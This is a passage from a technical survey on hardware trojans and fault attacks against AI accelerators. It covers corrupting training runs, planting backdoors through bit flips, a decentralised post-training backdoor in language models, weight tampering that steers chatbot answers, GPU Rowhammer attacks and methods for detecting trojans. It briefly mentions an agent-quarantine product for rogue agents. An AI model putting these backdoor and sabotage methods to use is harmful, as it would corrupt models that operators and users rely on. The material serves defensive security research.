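### Disclosed switches and agent controls

Buyers can test a disclosed disabling feature or refuse chips that have it, but they can do neither with a covert trojan, which even the manufacturer may not know about. However, if a disclosed feature relies on a secret key, an attacker who steals the key can disable chips without altering any circuit. The feature could also help conceal a trojan, because reviewers would expect to find circuitry that stops the chip and might overlook a small change to the condition that activates it. A feature that only reports a chip's location gives an attacker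 less to exploit.

News coverage also uses "kill switch" for products that stop AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Lacsina's *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes Sentry, which NVIDIA announced in September 2026. Sentry runs on a separate data processing unit and can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to exceed its permitted access. Sentry stops the agent, not the GPU, so it is not evidence that NVIDIA's AI chips contain a kill switch.

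### Signs of a sabotaged fleet

A coordinated shutdown would disable chips of one design on the same date or after the same number of running hours, while other designs in the same building kept working. Staggered failures might cluster in one production batch. Converge Digest reports that Fleet Intelligence records memory faults, temperature and power draw. Operators could compare these records with each chip's age and batch. Rewired multipliers would make more errors as they aged, and the errors would disappear at a lower clock speed. Memory-fault records would not show these errors, because they arise in the arithmetic.

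## Corrupting training

Errors that an accelerator makes during training can enter the model's weights and remain there after the operator replaces the chip, whereas errors made while running a finished model affect only the answers being computed. An attacker could use this to waste an expensive training run or to steer the model toward a chosen behavior, such as a backdoor. The first kind of harm is well documented because defective chips have accidentally disrupted real training runs. The evidence that hardware errors can steer a model comes from experiments on image classifiers that used faults rather than trojans. Nobody appears to have demonstrated a hardware trojan in an accelerator that was training a model.

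### From one chip to every copy

Large training runs usually keep many identical copies of the model and give each copy different data. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a run of this type on several groups of 8,960 TPUs, spread over more than one datacenter. Each training step has four parts:

1. Each copy passes its data forward through the layers and measures how wrong the output is.
2. It works backward through the layers to calculate a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect that error.
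3. The chips average the gradients from all the copies.
4. Every copy applies the same update, so the copies stay identical.

A wrong value from one chip affects every copy of the model within a single training step, but averaging shrinks the error. Suppose 1,024 chips each hold one copy, and the correct gradient for a certain weight is 0.01 on every chip. The chips use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits.

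| Error | Value from a faulty chip | Average of all copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Top exponent bit flips on one chip | About 3 × 10³⁶ | About 3 × 10³³ |
| Value is 1% too high on one chip | 0.0101 | 0.0100001 |
| Value is 1% too high on every chip | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |

Dividing the huge value by 1,024 hardly helps, and anyone tracking the size of the gradient would see it at once. The 1% error on one chip is easy to miss, because it adds very little to the average:

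0.01 × 1% ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.0000001

If each update is proportional to the gradient, these additions would take about 100,000 steps to add up to one ordinary step's gradient. Rounding would also remove them unless the chips average in a finer format than bfloat16, whose neighboring values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. But if all 1,024 chips make the same error, the additions equal an ordinary gradient after only 100 steps.

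Even a shared 1% error may be harmless. Adam, a common method for turning gradients into weight changes, divides each gradient by its typical recent size, which cancels any constant scaling. A small bias would have to keep pushing the weights in the same direction to do damage.

Averaging doesn't protect against an attacker who can make one chip send any value. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proves that a plain average can't withstand even one such participant. In the example, an attacker could change the average to −0.01 by having one chip send:

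1,024 × (−0.01) − 1,023 × 0.01 = −20.47

The attacker would need to know what the other chips were sending, though, and this value is about 2,000 times the normal size.

The damage also depends on where in the training step the error occurs. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on 16 NVIDIA H100 GPUs and simulated a permanent defect in one GPU. The error patterns came from simulations of the H100's actual circuit design, and only those that the chip's own protections would miss were used. Errors in the weight gradients did little harm, because averaging diluted them and the optimizer smoothed them over several steps. Errors in activations, or in the gradients passed from one layer back to the previous one, did much more harm, because they distort everything the chip calculates from those values before any averaging takes place. At comparable fault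 rates, these errors crashed about 60% of runs.

Very large models give trojans another way to corrupt training, because each copy of the model is split across many chips that pass activations to each other. *SENTINEL* (2026), a study of training among untrusted participants, found that some tampering that had little effect when applied to gradients severely disrupted training when applied to activations. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) traced the lasting effects of faults in a language model's forward pass to the query and key calculations, which determine the attention weights between tokens. A trojan designer would therefore disrupt training more with a few well-placed errors than with many random ones.

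### What defective chips have done

Silent data corruption is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on Trojans that corrupt training. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 servers that a cloud provider had rejected because they made silent errors. They trained the same model on each faulty server and on a healthy one, using software that made healthy servers produce identical results, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

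In any single step, the errors changed the gradient by at most 5.1% of its overall size. During pretraining, the loss (the measure of error that engineers watch) looked the same on all the servers, but the weights on the faulty ones drifted from the correct values. One server made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights quickly drifted too. The weights drifted at about the same rate on most of the servers, however often errors occurred, which suggests that even a small error can send training down a different path.

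A fault can change the course of training without making the final model worse. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model on question-answering tasks, most faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. Their answers differed no more than they would have if the training data had been in another order. But on one faulty server, the loss rose suddenly near the end of a task, and the resulting model scored zero, compared with 90.79% on the healthy server. Each model trained entirely on one server, so no copies on healthy servers diluted the errors.

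Tyagi and colleagues' 7,664 simulated runs had a similar mix of outcomes. Between 57% and 76% finished with normal perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Defects that caused errors in 1% of steps or fewer did not measurably change perplexity, while those active in 5% or more could do serious damage. Among runs of the smaller model in bfloat16, 26.9% crashed and 6.3% finished with noticeably changed perplexity. In some other runs, perplexity stayed close to normal but the model did worse on reading and reasoning tests. These percentages may not apply to much larger models, because the models tested had at most 355 million weights and *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025) links the damage to model size, among other factors.

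Records from large runs show how often such errors occur. Ma and colleagues cite Meta's report of six interruptions from silent corruption in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every nine days, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two during its first Gemini training. At ByteDance, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. For a run on 10,000 GPUs, this comes to:

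35,000,000 ÷ 18 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 194 hours, or about eight days

The three figures are close, although the companies counted different things. Meta counted interruptions, while ByteDance counted 18 incidents, only three of which caused a visible training failure. The other 15 could have gone unnoticed without special monitoring.

### Wasting a run

These records show that hardware errors can waste training, but a crash does fairly little damage. The operator restarts from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and loses the work done since then. An intermittent error can waste far more work because engineers don't know what to fix.

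*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. In one case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked in six of them, at different steps, and the other four were normal. Staff often spent days or weeks looking for a software bug before they suspected the hardware. Some of the GPUs failed on every replay of the work that had exposed them, while others failed on as few as one replay in 100 million. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a fault appears in 0.01% of attempts, finding it by conventional replay would take nearly three times as much computing as training the model.

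An attacker could aim for the same confusion, but large operators have become much faster at finding faulty chips. Google repeats any suspicious step during training and compares the results from each chip. In the Gemini 2.5 run, it repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real corruption, which is roughly one in 6,700 of all steps. Google usually found the faulty chip within minutes. ByteDance's system lets training resume within an hour.

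These systems assume that most chips are healthy. A trojan in the chip's design would be in all of them, so it may be able to do more harm than natural defects do. If a counter triggered the trojan, chips that started together could make the same error in the same training step, and averaging across chips would not dilute it. If data values triggered it, the chips would usually err at different times because they process different data, and averaging would dilute each error as it does an ordinary fault.

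### Planting a backdoor with faults

To steer a model, the attacker has to make it learn something specific from the errors. Cai, Zhang and Yao tested this on image classifiers in *On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory*, presented at the HOST hardware-security conference in 2022. The victim trains a model with clean data on a cloud machine, and the attacker runs an ordinary program on the same machine that uses Rowhammer to flip bits in memory. The attacker knows part of the model's structure but not the training data.

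The attacker targets a feature map, the set of activations a convolutional layer produces for a picture. Whenever the network trains on a picture from the attacker's chosen class, the attacker disturbs the picture's feature map in the same way. The network gradually learns to associate the disturbance with that class.

After training, the attacker needs a mark that produces a similar disturbance when added to an ordinary picture. To find one, the attacker tries black and white for each pixel in a small square, keeps whichever raises the chosen class's score, and goes over the square three times. This takes about 2,900 queries for the 22-by-22-pixel square used in the tests.

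The attack was limited to flipping one bit in each channel of one image's feature map per batch of 64. Flipping a bit in the exponent made a change large enough for the network to learn but too small to derail training.

| Pictures | Network | Accuracy lost (points) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | VGG16 | 0.0 | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | AlexNet | 0.2 | 99.9% |
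| CIFAR-10 (objects) | SqueezeNet | 2.8 | 100.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | VGG13 | 0.2 | 100.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet18 | −0.1 | 100.0% |

Accuracy fell by 0.60 points on average. When Cai and colleagues ran the same search for a mark on an unaltered model, the mark worked less than 25% of the time, so the faults had created most of the effect. On VGG16, the attack still worked when it targeted only 10% of the batches.

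Cai and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that training can turn temporary faults into a permanent backdoor, but weaker evidence that an attacker could deliver the faults. They modeled the bit flips instead of inducing them with Rowhammer during training. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and VGG16's feature map has 64 channels, so ten passes through the data would need about 500,000 flips, each at the right place and moment. Even at the 10% rate, the attack would need about 50,000. They also assumed that the attacker could tell which feature maps belonged to the chosen class. The networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, so the results don't cover training from scratch.

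Other fault attacks have similar results. In *FooBaR* (2021), Breier, Hou and colleagues disturbed a digit classifier's ReLU functions while it trained on one class. They could then compute images that the trained network would assign to that class, with a success rate of 60% to 100%. An attacker must use these computed images and can't simply add a mark to any photograph. *DeepBaR* (2024) extended the method to larger image networks during fine-tuning, but retraining on the attack images cut the success rate to about 5%.

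The closest result for language models comes from a software attack. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev et al., 2026), several parties train a model together, each responsible for some of its layers. A malicious party that controlled only a middle section planted a backdoor, which still worked in 60% of cases after further safety training. This shows that an attacker can steer a model without controlling the data or the whole network. However, such a party can run any software on its own section, while a hardware trojan is limited to the logic built into the chip.

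### What a training trojan would have to do

A trojan wouldn't need Rowhammer, since a circuit on the memory path could flip the bits directly, but it would still have to recognize the right training examples. In Cai and colleagues' attack, the class label is separate from the picture, and the chip doesn't need it until after the forward pass, when the feature map has already gone through the later layers. A trojan would therefore have to find the label early or recognize the class from the picture. A counter couldn't pick out the right examples, because training software normally shuffles the data.

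A trojan that corrupts training would probably have to be programmable, like the weight-swapping trojan, because its designer couldn't know the model's structure or number format. But an attacker who could reprogram it during a run could probably poison the training data or edit a checkpoint instead, though the altered file might later expose the attacker.

A trojan that only wastes training runs avoids most of these problems. It has to detect roughly when a chip is training and cause errors large or frequent enough to ruin the run. The field evidence makes such an attack credible, but it doesn't show that anyone could build the trojan and get it past a chip maker's checks.

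### Signs of corrupted training

A large error would cause a spike in the loss or gradient, or an invalid number. A small one might leave the loss unchanged while the weights drifted away from those of an exact repeat on healthy chips. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) found that recomputing a suspicious step limits the damage from intermittent faults. With a data-triggered trojan, however, the error would recur on every chip of that design, so the investigator should repeat the step on a chip of a different design. A counter-triggered error would probably not appear in the repeat, but would return after the same number of operations. A planted backdoor would remain in the saved weights, so a scan of the model could find it even after the operator had scrapped the hardware.

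## Would these attacks carry over to datacenter GPUs and TPUs?

No published work appears to demonstrate a hardware trojan in a datacenter GPU or TPU, although some surveys treat the threat as established. Smith and Ingram say that trojans in GPUs or TPUs can corrupt models, insert backdoors and extract information, but they describe no such trojan and cite another survey, from 2021. HAMLOCK excludes commercial GPUs from its threat model, and the other hardware trojans that force a chosen answer ran on FPGAs or in simulation. The main reason to doubt that these trojans would work in a datacenter is the semantic gap.

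### The argument from the semantic gap

The argument applies to payloads with a specific aim, such as making a language model answer "yes" instead of "no". A payload like that has to change particular numbers, and a circuit in a datacenter chip would have trouble finding them for six reasons:

1. The designers finish the chip before anyone has trained the models it will run.
2. Software decides where each weight and activation sits in memory.
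3. Kernels, the programs that carry out single operations on the chip, cut large matrices into tiles and share them among many arithmetic units.
4. Operators spread a large model over several chips, so no single chip handles all of it.
5. Number formats change from one model to the next.
6. Servers process many customers' requests together in a batch.

The first TPU illustrates several of these. According to Jouppi and colleagues, Google wanted a chip flexible enough for the networks of 2015 and later, not just those of 2013. The TPU's driver software, which Google changes often, compiles each model on first use and writes the weights into memory that can hold many models at once. The six production networks ran in batches ranging from 8 to 200 inputs.

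Changing the number format can turn a precise payload into a random error. Adding 1 to the exponent of a bfloat16 number doubles it. If those 16 bits instead hold two 8-bit numbers, the same change reverses the sign of one of them.

### One logit on eight GPUs

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and its last layer turns 8,192 activations into one logit per token. The operator runs the model on eight GPUs and processes 64 requests at a time. A customer asks whether a contract is valid. The right answer is "no", but the attacker wants the model to answer "yes", which is token 70,000, counting from zero.

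1. The server's software puts the customer's request in row 17 of the batch. By the next token it may be in row 12, because finished requests leave and new ones join.
2. The GPUs work through the layers together. Each holds an eighth of every layer's weights, and they exchange partial results along the way.
3. Each GPU calculates the logits for 16,000 tokens. Token 70,000 falls to the fifth GPU.
4. A kernel cuts that GPU's table of results, 64 requests by 16,000 tokens, into 125 tiles that are each 128 tokens wide. The logit for "yes" is in tile 47, which goes to whichever streaming multiprocessor is free.
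5. The multiprocessor adds up 8,192 products in 128 slices. Until the last slice, the running sum is not yet the logit.
6. Software collects the logits from all eight GPUs and picks a token.

The attacker's target is one of 1,024,000 logits that the fifth GPU calculates in this step. The weights used to calculate it take up 16 KiB, about a millionth of the weights the GPU holds if the whole model has 70 billion 16-bit weights. On four GPUs instead of eight, the logit would move to the third GPU. With tiles 256 tokens wide, it would be in tile 24.

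What a circuit on the fifth GPU could work out depends on where it sits:

| Location | What it could recognize | What it could not recognize |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic unit | The size of a number, or an exact bit pattern | The layer, token or customer a number belongs to |
| Memory controller | Addresses, and repeated sweeps through the weights | Which address holds the weights for "yes" |
| Scheduler that hands out tiles | Which kernel is starting and how many tiles it has | What the matrix represents |
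| Link to the other GPUs | The size and rhythm of the exchanges | What the customer asked |

The scheduler may be the best place for a trojan to detect the logit calculation, which runs once per token and has an unusual size. This is easier than reconstructing whole networks from GPU traffic, as Hu and colleagues attempted. But detecting the calculation does not identify the logit for "yes". The logit for "no" may also be on another GPU, in which case the trojan couldn't measure the gap between the two and would have to add a large amount blindly. If it did so for the whole column, all 64 customers would get "yes" as their next token.

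### What could narrow the gap

An attacker who can configure the trojan after manufacture, as Warnecke and colleagues propose, doesn't have to predict the model. In the example, the attacker would load the address of the weights for "yes" and update that address whenever the operator changed the model or the number of GPUs.

That address may be easier to predict than the argument suggests, because the software that chooses it may choose the same one each time. GPUHammer found that NVIDIA GPUs place very large blocks of data at the same physical locations from one run to the next, and GPUThor relied on the same regularity when one customer has the GPU to themselves. A server that loads the same model into an otherwise empty GPU might therefore put the weights for "yes" in the same place after every restart. GPUHammer suggests randomizing the locations as a defense against Rowhammer, and this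 would also hinder a trojan that relies on addresses.

Software or firmware could also send the trojan instructions on where to act. A malicious driver can detect which kernel is about to run and where its results will go, and it could pass this information to the circuit through an unusual instruction or address. This would close most of the gap, but a driver with that much control could also change the results itself. Adding a trojan to malicious software makes sense mainly if the attacker expects the software to be inspected closely and wants its malicious part to look harmless.

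The data can also carry a signal, as the large activations of HAMLOCK's altered neurons do. On a GPU, a model's supplier could in principle plant a recognizable pattern among the weights so that the trojan circuit could find its target wherever the software put it. The pattern would have to survive conversion to another number format and the splitting of the weights across chips. The supplier would usually have to know about the trojan and plant the pattern after the chip's design was finished.

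Finally, a few operations hardly change from model to model. Nearly every network multiplies matrices, and most operators use the GPU maker's own library to do it. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, an attack that changed a single instruction in a widely used NVIDIA mathematics library. The accuracy of major image classifiers fell from as much as 80% to roughly zero, with a negligible effect on response time. The change was in software, but it shows how much depends on one shared operation. A trojan in the corresponding circuit could damage many models without identifying any of them, but it could not use that operation alone to choose "yes" for one customer.

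### TPUs and chips built for one model

| Chip | When its designers or users fix the model | Where a given neuron's value appears |
|---|---|---|
| Datacenter GPU | When software loads the model | On whichever multiprocessor is free |
| TPU | When software compiles the model | In a predictable column, until the software changes the schedule |
| Edge chip built for one network | During design, though the weights may change | Often on the same wire |
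| Chip with hard-wired weights | During design, weights included | On a known wire, or on a shared wire at a known time |

A TPU falls between a GPU and an edge chip in how easily these attacks would carry over, because its hardware is more regular than a GPU's. Jouppi and colleagues report that the first TPU, which has a single grid, uses only about a dozen instructions. Each matrix instruction specifies the size of the calculation and where its inputs and outputs go, and a separate instruction sends results back to the host computer. A trojan that read those instructions could detect when results were leaving the chip, and the chip's deterministic timing would help it count clock cycles. But it would still need the software's plan to identify each score.

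Google designs TPUs, writes their compiler and trains its own models on them, so an insider there could learn more about the likely workload than a supplier of one circuit block to NVIDIA could. Google designed, checked, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months, so an insider might have known which networks it would run first, though probably not their final weights. Later TPUs also train models and have additional computing units, so the simple description from 2017 fits them less well.

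Building one model's weights into a chip's circuits removes much of the semantic gap, because the model is finished before the chip is made, its number format is fixed, and drivers can't move the weights. Anyone with the finished design could use Clements and Lao's 2018 method to choose which neurons to target. The attacker would still have to deliver the trigger through the text of a request and, if the chip processes several requests at once, act on the right one. If the factory's masks contained the weights, an attacker could steal them from the masks without a trojan.

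### Damage that needs no meaning

Trojans can stop, slow or wear out a chip without bridging the semantic gap, and GPUHammer shows that a payload can also ruin a model's accuracy without bridging it.

Lin and colleagues found a weak bit in an A6000's memory and moved the model by random distances, so that a different weight, picked at random, landed on the bit each time. Within eight tries, the five image classifiers had lost an average of more than 99% of their original accuracy. ResNet50 fell from 80.26% to 0.08%, about what guessing would give with 1,000 possible labels. News reports round this to a fall from 80% to 0.1%.

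The attack worked because the weak bit always landed on the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. Flips in the bits after the exponent changed accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points. In 32-bit models, none of the available flips reached the highest exponent bit, so the damage was limited. A trojan that set this bit would therefore need information about the number format, but not about the model, its layers or its position in memory. The owner would soon notice a model performing at chance, so the payload suits sabotage better than a long-term secret attack.

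GPUHammer worked only if the attacker's program shared the GPU with the victim's, error correction was off, and the memory-management software gave the victim space that the attacker had just released. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* identifies operators of shared cloud machines as the users most at risk. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, which slowed machine-learning tasks by up to 10% in the researchers' tests.

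### The defeat of error correction

In 2026, other groups and the Toronto team turned Rowhammer against a GPU's page tables, the records that show where each program's data is stored. Corrupting these can give an attacker access to the whole memory, and then to the host computer. Lin and colleagues compare the published attacks on the A6000:

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte, error correction off | Main result |
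|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined image classifiers |
| GeForge | 18 | Took over the host computer |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Took over the host computer despite its memory protection |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Took over the host computer |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Crashed the GPU and took over the host computer with error correction on |

The memory protection in the third row is the IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach. GeForge and GDDRHammer needed it off. GPUBreach got around it through a flaw in NVIDIA's driver and took less than 20 seconds on the A6000.

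Error correction had stopped all the attacks before GPUThor. The A6000 appears to protect its memory in 16-byte blocks. It repairs one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but with three it may "repair" the wrong bit and report nothing. GPUThor hammers the target rows much harder than earlier attacks, which makes several flips in one block more likely. With error correction on, GPUThor produced 94 detected but uncorrectable errors and one silent error.

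Even a detected error can help the attacker, because the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the program. If the IOMMU is off, the attacker can use the corrupted page table to change the host's memory before the program stops. The attack that used a silent error also worked with the IOMMU on. The team needed about four days to find usable bits and then less than two minutes to get control of the memory. An operator might notice a sudden rise in corrected errors, but the A6000's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

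These attacks haven't yet worked on the largest datacenter chips. GPUThor caused no bit flips on the HBM cards it tested, and GPUHammer caused none on an A100. Server GPUs from the A100 onward can also confine many memory errors to the program that caused them. Lin and colleagues expect Rowhammer to be harder but not impossible on newer memory, because the memory's built-in error correction can also fail when several bits flip together.

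The Rowhammer results are strong evidence that one wrong bit can ruin a network, whatever caused the error. They give little evidence about whether someone could get a malicious circuit into a GPU, keep it dormant during testing and activate it later, because the experiments all used chips as NVIDIA and its suppliers made them. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, uses the fall in accuracy to 0.1% to argue that nobody can vouch for a model without vouching for the silicon, and calls the vulnerability a flaw that no software patch can fix. But an owner could block GPUHammer by changing a setting, and that change would not remove a trojan.

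### Eclypsium's demonstration

GPUHammer ruins a model, but the security company Eclypsium showed in October 2026 that an attacker can steer a language model by altering its weights while it runs. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the work as a partnership with NVIDIA.

A Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, gives two examples. One change raised the probability a model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Another made a model advise a patient with chest pain to stay home instead of seeking care. Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute and users notice nothing. Eclypsium used NVIDIA's platform but says other hardware is also exposed.

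The attack exploits the time between checking a model and using it. An operator may verify the file's signature before loading it, but other parts of the system can change the weights once they are in memory. Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap" (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026). *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists the parts that control a running model, including firmware, memory controllers and management processors. The easiest target is the host computer, with its operating system and graphics drivers.

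An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block them, 何 reports. The spokesperson disputed how easily an attacker could reach the weights, but not that altering them changes the answers, which NVIDIA helped to demonstrate. Eclypsium sells products that check firmware and hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but two independent hardware-security experts endorsed its findings.

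The demonstration is better evidence than GPUHammer about trojan payloads with a specific aim, because it shows that changes to the weights in memory can push a language model toward a chosen answer on a datacenter platform. Two examples don't show how reliably this works on other questions, or that a small circuit could do it, because privileged software can locate the weights and compute the changes elsewhere. The attack needed a compromised system rather than a compromised chip, although CNN's headline, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026, as carried by other outlets), could lead readers to think that Eclypsium had found a malicious chip.

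### Easier ways to get the same effect

An attacker who wants wrong answers from a datacenter model has several options that don't require access to a chip's design:

| Method | What the attacker needs | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Poison the model through a software flaw | A vulnerable program | A patch and a clean copy of the model |
| Edit a shared library in GPU memory | Control of that memory | Reloading the library |
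| Flip bits with Rowhammer | A program on the GPU, and vulnerable memory | Reloading the weights |
| Change weights from the host computer | Privileged access to the host | Cleaning the host and reloading the weights |
| Add a firmware implant | A flaw in the firmware or its update system | Rewriting the firmware |
| Insert a hardware trojan | Access to the design, tools or factory, often years ahead | Replacing the chip |

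Software flaws are probably the easiest route for an attacker. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) describes how researchers used a flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw software to reach Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. They used DNS rebinding, which lets a web page contact services on the victim's private network, and made lasting changes to the model's behavior. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in August 2026. An attacker using a design-level trojan would have had to start work years earlier and could not have tested the trojan on the target model.

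A firmware backdoor can offer some of a hardware trojan's persistence with less effort. Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* warns that an attacker could remotely install a backdoor in the management controller of NVIDIA's DGX servers, a separate computer that supervises the machine. The backdoor could then control all the software on the server, including language models. It could also survive reinstalling the operating system, and the attacker could update it when the operator changed the model, which isn't possible with a hardware trojan. The warning comes from a security vendor and does not describe an actual attack.

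Model thieves also have alternatives to hardware Trojans. Smith and Ingram cite an attack that copied entire models by recording unencrypted traffic on PCIe, the connection between a host computer and its GPU. The attack requires physical access to the machine but no altered chip.

A hardware trojan makes more sense when the attacker can't get software onto the target machines, or wants to affect every chip of one design at once. An operator that runs only its own code on an isolated network blocks most of the easier attacks, but a date-triggered trojan could still stop its chips. Making one of the operator's models output "yes" for one customer would require far more information, which the attacker would have few ways to send into an isolated network.

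## Testing an accelerator before it is put to work

A chip's designer can look for a trojan at more stages than a buyer can, because the designer has the circuit's code and layout and the buyer has only the finished chip. The table lists the tests in the order a designer could run them. The buyer of a datacenter GPU has to start at the third row, with the test that uses known inputs.

| Test | Chip designer | GPU buyer | What a pass establishes |
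|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the design code | Yes, except for locked bought-in blocks | No | Reviewers saw nothing suspicious |
| Prove properties of the design | Yes | No | The design code obeys those properties for every input |
| Run known inputs on the chip | Yes | Yes | No payload changed the results during the test |
| Measure power and timing | Yes, often region by region | Only whole-card power and running times | No addition was large enough to stand out |
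| Open some chips and photograph the circuits | Yes, with the layout for comparison | Possible, but without the layout | Those chips match the layout |

Inspection and proof can't reveal a change that a foundry makes later, so even a designer with perfect code has to test finished chips.

### Inspecting the design

A production accelerator has too much code for reviewers to read every line with equal care. *TrojanLoC* uses a language model to give each line a suspicion score, and real trojan lines ranked in the top few percent. That cut the reviewers' work more than tenfold, but 3% of a million lines is still 30,000. Datacenter GPUs combine several suppliers' chips in one package, and *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), a review, warns that current language-model tools don't account for the connections and trust boundaries between such chips.

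### Proving what the design cannot do

Simulation tests a circuit on some inputs, while formal verification uses software to prove that a stated property holds for every input, or to produce a counterexample. In *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, a study from the DVCon verification conference, Chen, Huang and colleagues tried both methods on a small circuit that classifies handwritten digits. They built five trojans that wait for a particular sequence of inputs, count down and then act on every image.

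| Payload | Accuracy once active |
|---|---|
| None | 99.64% |
| Replaces one of nine pixel inputs | 96.96% |
| Replaces five of nine pixel inputs | 45.42% |
| Replaces all nine pixel inputs | 11.40% |
| Replaces the weights | 6.32% |
| Leaks the weights and biases | 99.64% |

Seven days of simulation with random images never set off the trigger.

The team then used a commercial tool, JasperGold, to check two rules. All data entering the convolution circuit must come from memory, and no weight may travel from memory to the chip's output without passing through that circuit. The tool reported an illegal path in each of the five designs, in 0.3 seconds on average. It didn't matter how rare the trigger was, because the tool analyzes every possible path instead of waiting for the right input.

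But the researchers knew which trojans they were looking for, and the two rules fit those trojans closely. A trojan that changes a value along a permitted path, as HAMLOCK does with the logits, could satisfy both rules. Catching it would require another rule that defines the correct result of each calculation. Chen and colleagues wrote such rules by hand for their circuit, which has only four layers with weights.

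Proofs of this type are already practical for the arithmetic units. *TensorLift* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a 16-by-16 systolic array from the Gemmini generator and proves that a short description of one unit's multiply-and-add matches the design code for all 2⁶⁰ possible inputs. The proof took about 25 milliseconds, whereas trying every input at a billion a second would take 36 years. One proof covers all 256 units because they come from the same code.

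Gao and colleagues developed their method to generate compilers, but it would also help a reviewer find trojans. It reduced the description of the unit's behavior from 686 lines to 49, and an added function would be hard to overlook in so few lines. The description of the circuit that controls the array shrank much less, from 997,760 lines to 759,360, which would leave an attacker far more room to hide a trigger.

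*A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that compares two copies of the same design, given the same input but possibly different histories. It needs neither a clean design nor a description of correct behavior. If the copies can behave differently, the circuit's behavior depends on its history. The check can start from any state, so a counter that takes years to fill is no harder to find than one that takes a second. The method caught all 28 trojans tested in encryption circuits.

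Comparing two copies of the accelerator should work against the FINN-Tro counter, although nobody has reported trying it. The counter could be about to reach its limit in one copy and have just started in the other, so the logits would differ. The method misses triggers that depend only on the current input, since both copies would react the same way. It also assumes that each result is independent of earlier inputs. An accelerator that keeps weights or a language model's key-value cache between operations breaks that assumption, so engineers would have to explain many harmless differences.

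Large proofs can also run out of time. *SLED-IFV* (2026) has a language model split a proof into smaller steps, which a conventional solver checks, so a bad suggestion can't produce a false proof. The method was up to 603 times faster and completed two proofs that had previously hit a 12-hour limit. These proofs are about information flow, or whether a secret can influence an output. On an accelerator, every correct answer depends on the weights, so a rule against any influence would fail on a clean chip. The designer needs a narrower rule, like the DVCon study's rule about permitted paths.

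### An AI-assisted check of NVDLA

In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) gave language models a larger role. Their automated system examined one module of NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design. The module receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the accelerator. The system listed what needed protection, proposed a threat and wrote the tests.

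In simulation, the module accepted all 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission. Thirty reached other parts of the accelerator, and one went to an unused address. The request format has no field for the sender's privileges. Hasan and colleagues attribute this weakness only to the module, because another circuit in a complete chip may block unauthorized requests before they reach it.

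The study is evidence that AI can help engineers find a missing safeguard. The researchers neither inserted a trojan nor looked for one, so the study doesn't show whether AI can find one. They also didn't test the arithmetic array, and their case study used only simulation, although their survey covers formal verification. The open configuration path could still help an attacker who needs to program a dormant trojan after the chip is sold.

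### Known inputs and exact answers

A tester can run a model on the finished chip, save the activations after each layer and compare them with a reference. The first mismatch shows which layer to investigate. A GPU normally writes these activations to memory, where software can read them, but software usually can't read the running sums inside an arithmetic unit. On an edge chip, the tester may be able to read only the final answer.

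But chips that haven't been tampered with can also give different results, as the rounding backdoors showed. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) found that additions inside NVIDIA's Tensor Cores follow none of the rounding rules in IEEE 754, the usual standard for computer arithmetic. *Hawkeye* (2026) concluded that Tensor Cores cut off the lowest bits when they line up numbers for addition.

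Suppose a chip starts with 1 and adds four products of 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006 each. The exact total is about 1.00000024. According to the published descriptions, four sound units would return:

| Unit | How it adds | Result |
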